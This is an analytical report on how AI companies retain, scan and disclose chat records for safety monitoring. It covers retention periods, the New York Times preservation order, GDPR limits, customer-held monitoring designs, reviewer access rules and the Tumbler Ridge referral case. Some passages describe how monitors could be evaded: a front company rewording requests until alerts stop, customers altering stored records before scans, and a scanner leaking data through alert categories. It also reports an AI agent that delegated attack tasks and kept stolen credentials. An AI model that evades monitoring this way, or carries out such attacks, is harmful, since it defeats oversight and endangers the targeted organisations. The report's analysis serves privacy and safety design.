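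Reports conflict on whether customers who store their own records must keep them for 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that they must, and The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* called this likely. A later article, The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, reports that customers will follow their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give its length.

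### The evidence for 30 days

Anthropic's help pages and September announcement explain why a monitor needs some memory, but they don't give figures that compare 30 days with 7 or 90. The announcement calls for storage over "a meaningful period of time". For the threat model, the help pages refer readers to a technical white paper.

The stated reasons for keeping records could support quite different retention periods. An automated attacker can send hundreds of variations in an hour, while an espionage campaign can last for months. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, argued that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour". If most of the benefit comes within days, keeping records for a week might be enough.

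Other companies' retention periods differ, so they don't settle the question. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for business customers for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, has a standard period of 90 days, or 60 days for certain models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic itself once kept business customers' prompts for 90 days if they might violate its rules, according to its *Data input controls and audit*.

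Retention periods of 60 days at Google and "at least 30" at Anthropic for the same family of models look more like separate policy choices than two estimates of how detection improves with longer retention. Still, these companies may face different kinds of misuse, which could justify different periods. Anthropic could make a stronger case by publishing the share of confirmed attacks it would have missed with a 7-day limit, without describing any attack or naming a customer.

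### Consumer chats

For ordinary users, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules on deleted chats but differ more on flagged ones. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Record | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | As long as reasonably necessary; the user can delete it at any time |
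| Deleted chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for rule violations, disputes and legal duties |
| De-identified chat | May remain after the user deletes the original | Up to 5 years in training systems, if the user allows training |
| Flagged chat | Longer than 30 days after deletion if security requires it | Up to 2 years |
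| Safety score of a flagged chat | No period given | Up to 7 years |

For safety reasons, OpenAI may also hold on to temporary chats for as long as 30 days.

Both companies can hold saved chats for years, so they need a limit on how far back a monitor may look, as well as deletion dates. A company could store ten years of someone's chats for that person's own use but let the monitor read only the last 30 days. This would reduce coincidental matches and stop an angry remark from counting against someone years later, but it would not reduce what a thief could steal.

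Anthropic's longer periods begin when its automated systems flag a chat as violating its rules, and its policy doesn't require a reviewer to confirm the violation first. In the example service, a monitor that wrongly flags 1,000 harmless users a week would produce about 104,000 wrong flags over two years. If the company kept all the flagged chats for that long, most of the conversations it stored as suspicious would be harmless. A company can avoid this by returning a chat to the ordinary schedule as soon as a reviewer clears it.

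The seven-year period for scores is harder to defend. A long record might help Anthropic recognize repeat offenders, but the company can keep a score for five years after the chat it rates is gone.

Businesses can face a minimum retention period for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI lets the owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace choose how long to keep chats, with a minimum of 90 days. It warns that a shorter history gives ChatGPT fewer past chats to refer to. Personalization can therefore lead businesses to keep chats longer, even when the safety monitor would work just as well with a shorter history.

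### What overrides deletion

Deletion schedules usually include an exception for safety investigations. This is reasonable for a specific case, since a company can't investigate an attack after erasing the evidence. The exception becomes a problem when it is broad enough to cover almost anything.

In May 2026, OpenAI widened the exception that lets it keep business workspaces' deleted chats beyond 30 days, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*. The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* prints both versions. The old terms allowed this only if the law required it. The new terms also allow it when it is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". A monitor for violence exists to protect third parties, so these words could cover one suspicious chat or a whole archive. A narrower rule would require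 a named case, an approver and an expiry date.

Legal demands can also override a deletion schedule. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of private messages from a provider, and a judge must find probable cause to issue one. While the government seeks legal process, the Stored Communications Act lets it require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. How the act applies to chatbots is less settled. A warrant can yield only what the company still holds, so a short retention period protects chats already erased, but not a saved history that goes back years.

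Lawyers in a civil case can demand records too, and a court can order a company to stop deleting them. They might also be able to get logs that customers hold. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain those logs.

### The New York Times preservation order

In 2025, a court order affected OpenAI's records of its users' chats. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, including chats that users had deleted.

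In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it had not told the court that it would voluntarily keep the deleted chats. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

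The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with developers who did not have zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025), writing for OpenAI as its chief operating officer, called the order an overreach.

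District judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. A safety monitor built on the same inference would treat deletion as a warning sign, even when a novelist deletes a draft for privacy.

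The parties negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of September 26, after 136 days. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts connected to a list of web domains, wherever the users were.

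The agreement gave no date for deleting the saved logs. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had not handed them over and that only a small legal and security team could open them. Still, someone who deleted a chat in May 2025 could not rely on the promise that it would disappear in June.

OpenAI said the saved data came from April to September, although the order was dated May 13. The data probably go back to April because OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase a deleted chat. If it had erased deleted chats within a week, the order would have captured about three fewer weeks of them.

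The court also made OpenAI hand over a sample from the tens of billions of logs it keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI offered to search 20 million de-identified conversations and produce only those involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. As National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains, he found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and limits on the data's use sufficiently protected privacy. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

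OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) stresses that this is one party's argument. Both sides could use the other chats as evidence of how ChatGPT normally behaves, but most of the people who wrote them probably had nothing to do with the dispute. In early November, the parties were still awaiting a ruling on whether OpenAI's copying was lawful.

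Deleting logs also carries legal risks. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations have asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs. A company is in a stronger position if it wrote its deletion schedule before any lawsuit and can pause deletion selectively. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A company with these controls can offer the court a narrower alternative to preserving everyone's chats.

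### Storage limitation in Europe

The storage-limitation principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation sets no general time limit, so the company has to justify its own. A detection curve would be good evidence. If it shows that keeping records for 30 days links many more serious cases than keeping them for 7, the company has a reason to choose the longer period. A flat curve after day 30 would be a reason not to keep them longer than that.

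The company needs a separate justification for each purpose it keeps a record for. If a user wants to keep an old conversation about a recipe, that justifies saving it in their history, but not letting a violence monitor search it indefinitely. A retention period of "at least 30 days" fits the principle poorly unless the company also sets a maximum. To keep a safety score for seven years, the company would need evidence that scores that old still help prevent harm.

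The principle does not apply to data that can no longer identify anyone, so a company can keep aggregate error rates indefinitely. Chat text is much harder to anonymize. Removing the angry user's name may not help if the conversation still describes the office, the colleague and the car.

Europeans can also ask a company to erase their data, which it must normally do without undue delay. ConductAtlas suggests that companies check whether a 30-day deletion window meets that standard. The regulation makes exceptions for legal claims and legal duties, but the duties must arise under EU or member-state law. An American preservation order therefore doesn't automatically qualify. For more than four months, OpenAI had to obey one that explicitly overrode deletions required by privacy laws. The later exemption for logs from Europe eased that conflict, but users elsewhere had no similar protection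 for the chats OpenAI had already set aside.

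## Who holds the records and who may read them

The 2025 preservation order could not apply to prompts that OpenAI had never stored. A company can't lose, browse or hand over records it doesn't have. But moving the records elsewhere doesn't determine who reads them, since a bank can keep every prompt in its own cloud account and still let another company's program scan them all.

Four questions describe the arrangement for any monitor:

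1. Who stores the records?
2. Who holds the encryption keys, without which the stored records are unreadable?
3. Whose software reads the text?
4. Which people may read it, and on what occasions?

Large US banks negotiated with Anthropic over nearly the same list. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the talks took months and involved eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the biggest banks.

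### Three designs for business customers

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced three designs since June 2026.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers who use Claude through them | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in an option still under development |
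| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Whose software reads the text | Anthropic's automated systems | Automated systems that Anthropic, Amazon or Google runs | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Which people may read it | A small set of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares the text |
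| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, and still the default | Public beta | Announced as a test with early customers |

The June design came with the 30-day rule. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations. Approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter or suppress. Eligible customers can also get their own logs of who opened their conversations.

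When it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers of flagged traffic help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted those reviewers to be their own employees, already cleared to see confidential files. Under the new system, software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Wells Fargo said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

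When the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the alert from its cloud storage or feed it into its existing security tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The alert contains no prompts or responses, so anyone who wants to know what happened has to open the conversation in the customer's own archive.

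OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access and the security software that might detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

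In that case, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer would receive the full alert and OpenAI would receive only its category and severity. OpenAI could then decide whether to act against the account. Its staff would not see the conversations unless the customer shared them. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

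In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Anthropic announced that flags go directly to the customer but didn't mention whether it gets a copy. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ordinary zero-retention agreements, so it may keep something similar here.

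### How far the rollouts have got

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that Anthropic's system now let business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is available to customers who buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, but not yet through Microsoft's Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in that company's environment. Customers have to pass an eligibility check, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

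Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers in August. OpenAI planned to start its wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither appears to have happened by early December. The Next Web pointed out that until the paper is published, outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that the system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

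Anthropic published a white paper on its June design. But when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, before the beta, neither company had explained in detail how its newer system works or published an independent audit.

### What "our staff can't see it" leaves out

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between employees' access to conversations and access by the company's systems, which neither announcement does clearly. Employees may be unable to see a conversation that the systems can read. A program searching for a cyberattack has to decrypt and process the text, wherever it is stored. The model also needs the readable prompt to answer it.

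Keeping staff out is still a large gain. Software doesn't gossip, recognise a neighbour's name or copy out a remark for blackmail. But some of the privacy costs remain when only software reads:

- An alert can cost a customer its account even if no human being has looked at the conversation behind it.
- Whoever writes the software can change what it looks for. A program that searches for cyberattacks today could search for trade secrets after an update, and neither company has published the criteria it uses.
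- A thief who takes control of the scanner may be able to read whatever it reads.
- A government that can't demand stored chats from the provider might instead demand that the provider search for something new.

In terms of contextual integrity, removing human reviewers takes away one recipient of the text, but the company still infers a suspicion from the text and acts on it.

### What keys, secure hardware and audits can prove

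Customer-held keys protect records in storage. Someone who steals the disk can't read the records, and neither can a provider employee without access to the key. The customer can also log each use of the key, and can withdraw the key to make the stored records immediately unreadable to everyone else. But for the monitor to work, the customer must let the scanner decrypt the text, and the key doesn't limit what the scanner does with it afterward.

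Secure hardware addresses that later stage. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Confidential computing means running a program in a part of the computer that the computer's owner can't look into. Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance which program is running there. In a typical arrangement, they work together as follows:

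1. The processor loads the scanning program into memory that it keeps encrypted, so the machine's operator can't read it.
2. The processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer approved.
4. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to the program.
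5. The program reads the conversations and sends out an alert if it finds something.

This shows that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, as long as the chip has no flaw an attacker can exploit. It doesn't show that the program sends out only what the company promised, so somebody still has to read the code to confirm that. Every update changes the fingerprint, so somebody also has to approve each new version. A provider that needs to respond to a new attack within hours won't want to wait for a thousand customers to do so. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and incidents. Neither company says in its announcement that its system uses secure hardware.

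A narrow alert format makes the scanner's code easier to trust. Suppose an alert can name one of 16 categories and one of 4 severity levels. There are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A scanner designed to leak data through its alerts would need 1,000 of them to send 750 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph, plus whatever it could signal through their timing. If alerts included a free-text summary, one would be enough. Even a 6-bit alert can do damage, because "Biological weapons, high severity" beside the name of a drug company is a serious accusation.

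An outside auditor can check things that no chip can measure, such as how many people have reviewer access, whether they had a reason for each file they opened, and whether customers who appealed got an answer. But an audit covers only the period the auditor examined and the systems the company let the auditor see, and the company could change the scanner the following week. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. A customer with sensitive files should therefore ask for attestation of the software, if the provider can offer it, and for regular audits of the people.

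### Showing staff only groups

Another way to limit what staff see is to show them patterns across many users. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model extracted features, such as the topic, from each conversation. Software then grouped similar conversations, and the model wrote a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Analysts saw only groups that met a minimum size, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones.

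Such a system can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, though no single conversation broke the rules. The system can also reveal a monitor's mistakes. If a large share of the flags for violence fall in a group called "drafting crime fiction", an engineer can see the problem without reading any user's drafts.

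But the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides them from the analyst. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 2% of harmless users and 4% of dangerous ones ask in a given week how to find someone's car. In the service with one million users, 100 of them dangerous, the group "finding out where someone parks" would contain about 20,000 people, four of them dangerous. The analyst would learn that the question is common, but not which four people are dangerous. A group small enough to isolate those four would no longer protect its members' privacy.

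Anthropic had to trace the group back to particular accounts to remove the spam network. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations and then acting on the account. A group summary can start that work, but acting on an account requires identifying it. Aggregated analysis is therefore most useful for deciding what a monitor should look for and for measuring its errors. It can't replace a monitor that warns about one person, and software still has to process every conversation to produce the groups.

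### Who corrects a false alarm

Customers can judge some alerts better than the AI company can. Suppose the person in Houze's example works for a bank, which pays her to break into its systems and report security flaws. The bank's security team could clear the alert in minutes by checking her assignment. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI would see a convincing attack and might never learn that the bank had ordered it.

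Gogia observes that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A small customer, such as a ten-person firm, may have no security team and may not know what to do with an alert that contains no text. It might ignore a real credential theft, or fire an innocent employee to be safe.

The provider also loses a way to learn from its mistakes. Suppose a flaw in the scanner causes two false alarms a month at each of 1,000 customers. A provider that reviewed them all would see the same mistake 2,000 times and fix the scanner, but each customer sees only two and dismisses them. Pogorelec notes that under Anthropic's new system, the stored conversations can't be used to train classifiers either. The provider could recover some of this information by asking customers to label each alert, for example as "authorised testing" or "misuse", and send back the label with no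 other text.

OpenAI's design makes appeals harder, because OpenAI can act against a customer based on an alert's category and severity. The customer can contest the decision by sharing the relevant conversations, but a law firm may not be free to share conversations that contain a client's secrets. The customers who most need privacy may therefore find it hardest to appeal. A reviewer both sides trust, such as an outside lawyer bound by confidentiality, could read the conversations and report only whether the alert was right.

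### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A company wants to know if a thief is using its login, if an employee is attacking a competitor from the office, or if an AI agent has broken into a database that nobody asked it to access. Pogorelec recounts an operation, documented in Anthropic's September threat report, against roughly 50 organisations, any of which would have welcomed a warning. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

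A front company set up to run such an operation would also welcome the warning, because it would learn that the monitor had flagged something and could reword its requests until the alerts stopped. Both of the newer designs have this weakness, since both tell the customer about alerts. Even in an honest company, the person who receives the alerts may be the one who caused them.

A dishonest customer that controls the storage might also delete or alter records before the next scan. The provider could detect this by keeping a hash of each record and comparing the stored records against the hashes. Neither company's announcement describes such a check.

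Providers can still vet customers before granting access and use classifiers to block individual requests as they arrive. Anthropic names misuse as one reason it may withdraw its temporary zero-retention offer. OpenAI goes further with its signal, because it can suspend a customer that ignores the alerts. However, its staff would have to do so without knowing whether the customer was an attacker or a bank testing its own defences.

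That risk is probably acceptable for most harms, since a suspension can be reversed. For a possible biological weapon, neither suspending the account nor leaving the matter to the customer seems enough. A contract could let an independent reviewer read the conversations behind an alert of the highest severity if the customer doesn't resolve it within a day. Customers would know in advance when an outsider could read their conversations, and a front company could not avoid review by ignoring the alert.

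### When alerts go to an employer

Most of the people who type prompts into these systems are employees, not the "customer" that businesses say the systems put in control. The newer designs protect these employees against an outside software company by giving more information to their employer.

Under ordinary zero data retention, an employer could choose whether to log its workers' prompts. Anthropic's new system needs a stored window of traffic to scan, so a company that kept no log has to start one to use it. The alerts then help the employer decide which parts of the log to look at. Anthropic presents this as an extension of the monitoring companies have long done for insider risk, meaning harm done by their own staff.

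Workers tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a manager. They draft complaints about colleagues, ask whether a symptom is serious and rehearse how to resign. The angry user from the earlier examples might do all of this on a work account. If insomnia keeps that user online at unusual hours, the activity could trigger an alert about stolen credentials and lead a security analyst to open a week of the user's conversations.

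Whistleblowers have the most to lose when alerts go to their employer. A nurse who believes that her hospital overcharges patients might ask Claude to sort and export billing records for a regulator. To a monitor, this may look just like data theft. The alert would go to the hospital she is about to report, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic would at least have no stake in the outcome.

Wrong flags accumulate for workers as they do for consumers. If a company has 50,000 employees and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them at random each week, the chance that a given employee has at least one wrong flag after a year is 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%. About 2,500 employees would then have a wrong flag in a security system that may have no rule for removing it.

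A company can meet every demand that the banks made of Anthropic and still treat its own staff badly. It can reduce the harm to them by sending alerts to a small security team and keeping them from line managers and the personnel department unless an investigation confirms misconduct. It can also delete cleared alerts and forbid searches of the archive that don't start from an alert. It should tell workers plainly what it stores. Providers could write some of these conditions into their contracts, since their systems create the need for the archive.

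### Why consumers get neither design

Neither of the newer designs covers ordinary users. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover the consumer ChatGPT plans, and zero data retention never applied to them. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is only for organisations.

Both designs depend on a customer who can investigate its own users. On a consumer plan, the customer is the user, so an alert about the angry user would go only to that user. For now, an employee or contractor of the provider therefore has to judge whether the draft chapter explains the question about parking.

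Parts of these designs could still work for consumer monitoring. A provider could run its monitor on secure hardware and show staff only a category and a severity until a case looked serious enough to open. It could also give consumer chats the controls that Anthropic promised businesses in June: no reading by default, only a few approved reviewers, and a log that those reviewers can't change. These limits matter more for consumers, who have no legal department to negotiate for them.

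### Access rules for a review team

When the provider's staff do read conversations, the provider can use the minimum necessary checklist to limit their access. The table applies the checklist's access questions to a team that reviews flags for planned violence.

| Role | What the person can open | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | The flagged messages and the conversation around them, under a case number | An open flag assigned to that reviewer |
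| Senior reviewer | Other conversations in the same account, as far back as the monitor may look | A written reason why the extract is not enough |
| Identity officer | Name and contact details | Two senior reviewers agree that the case may need a referral |
| Appeals reviewer | The case file and anything the user submits | An appeal, and no part in the original decision |
| Engineer | Verdicts, scores and counts | Separate approval to see any text |
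| Auditor | The access log and a random sample of cases | Reports to someone outside the review team |
| Advertising and sales staff | Nothing | None |

In the running example, the first reviewer would see only the two flagged chats, and the senior reviewer would have to record a reason before opening the third. Neither would need the novelist's name. Replacing the name with a case number gives only partial protection, since people often mention their own names and workplaces in chats, and software that masks such details will miss some.

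The number of people with access should depend on how much review work there is. In the earlier invented figures, the one-week monitor flagged 1,000 harmless users and 70 dangerous ones each week. At ten minutes a case, that is about 178 hours of work a week, enough for five full-time reviewers. If 200 employees can open the files, most of them have access that the work doesn't require.

A strict procedure can also be too slow. A reviewer who reads that someone has taken an overdose can't wait for two senior colleagues to agree. Many hospitals have a "break the glass" procedure that lets staff open a restricted record at once by giving a reason, and someone else checks the decision afterwards. A chatbot company could do the same, as long as someone checks every use. If reviewers use the emergency route every day, either the ordinary route is too slow or they are avoiding it.

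A tamper-proof log records that a reviewer opened a chat, but it can't show whether the reviewer had a good reason. The auditor has to match each entry to an open flag and look for odd patterns, such as a reviewer who opens far more chats than colleagues or keeps returning to one account. The log needs its own access limits because the accounts listed in it belong to people the company once suspected of planning violence.

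## When to tell police, parents or other outsiders

A company that finds a chat alarming can change the chatbot's answers or ban the account and later reverse either step, but it can't take back a call to the police or a message to the user's mother. Once police have a name and a suspicion, they follow their own rules, and the company no longer controls what happens to the user. Deciding not to report someone can also have consequences the company can't undo, as OpenAI found with a user in Canada.

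### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers read the chats. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but they decided not to.

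OpenAI banned the account. Its rule at the time was to report a user only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see.

Police say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people. She then killed a teaching assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at a nearby school, and died there, apparently by suicide. About 25 other people were injured. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

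By the end of February, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can report them, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

The new criteria still require the risk to be imminent. The killings came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, even though the user was dangerous.

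### What a longer memory could have changed

A longer chat history would probably not have changed the decision in June. The reviewers already had several days of chats, and the employees disagreed about what those chats meant. Older chats might have contained a name or a date, but OpenAI has not published any of them.

Linking the second account to the banned one would have given reviewers a second chance to report the user, with new messages and the knowledge that she had come back after a ban. This might have helped, but how much depends on what she wrote on the second account, which is also unknown.

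OpenAI could also have made better use of records it already had. O'Leary's letter dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", so some of it probably came before the killings. A company that loosens its criteria can apply the new ones to accounts it recently banned for violence. Such accounts are few compared with flags, and reviewers have already read them. This is a good reason to keep files on confirmed violations longer than files on flags that reviewers dismissed.

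OpenAI did not know that the police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The chats would have looked more serious to someone who knew about the guns, which is an argument for reporting some cases that seem borderline from the text alone. But the attack happened even though the police had already intervened, so nobody can know whether a report would have prevented it.

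### Lawsuits, a privacy investigation and a bill

The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported on the first seven families to sue. By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed the newer claims on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

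On September 21, the province announced its own lawsuit, filed in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended a report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the allegations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also declined to give the province the chats, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers missed something. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them.

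Canada's privacy regulators have not yet ruled on the referral decision. A May 2026 report by several privacy commissioners covered the data OpenAI uses for training and found that many users did not understand that this data included their conversations (LiveWire Calgary's *Privacy commissioners’ report on OpenAI emphasizes Calgarians’ need for better online safety* (2026)). British Columbia's commissioner is investigating the shooting separately. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents for that investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

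*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which is before the Canadian parliament, would set up a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The trigger is content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower bar than OpenAI's because the risk doesn't have to be imminent. A cautious lawyer might decide that the angry user's complaint on Monday and question about parking on Thursday meet it.

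The bill has some privacy protections. The Commission would have to consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines, and the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Large chatbot services would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for notifying police, how many notifications they made and to which agencies. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

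The bill frames the police guidelines as advice on what a company "should" do. An Epoch Times opinion piece argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will still push companies towards excessive caution. Even without a fine for ignoring the guidelines, a company that ignored them before an attack would be in a weak position in court. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's testimony to the committee studying the bill, points to the number of issues the bill leaves to later regulation. The Commission's guidelines would also set the details of the referral threshold later. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that amendments would follow in the new year.

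The reporting requirement would fill a gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the US child-exploitation clearing house, but it doesn't count referrals for violence. The company says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter, which suggests that it now contacts police far more often than governments contact it in an emergency. A useful report would also give the number of referrals that police found to be baseless.

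### What health law permits and Tarasoff requires

Doctors and therapists have dealt with this problem for decades. US health-privacy rules let a hospital or therapist disclose information about a patient if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public (45 CFR 164.512(j)). The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, and can be the person under threat. The disclosure must also be consistent with other law and professional ethics, and the minimum necessary rule still limits what it contains.

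The same provision treats past crimes differently from future ones. A hospital may tell police that a patient has admitted taking part in a violent crime that probably caused serious harm, but not if the patient said so in therapy or while asking for treatment for the tendency to commit such crimes. This protects people who are trying to change. A chatbot company could adopt a similar rule and not report a user who confesses to an old assault while asking how to control his temper.

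The health-privacy rule permits disclosure but doesn't require it. A duty to act comes from state law, and the best-known source is a California judgment. In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

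In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. The duty applies when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning the victim, telling police or taking other steps. Many US states have adopted some version of this duty, while others permit a warning but don't require one.

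The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users is an open legal question. A therapist has met the patient, knows their name, may know that they write crime novels, and can ask what they meant. The company has text from a stranger, who may have borrowed the account or invented the story. It also has no established professional standard for what a reviewer should have noticed, and it screens so many people that even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

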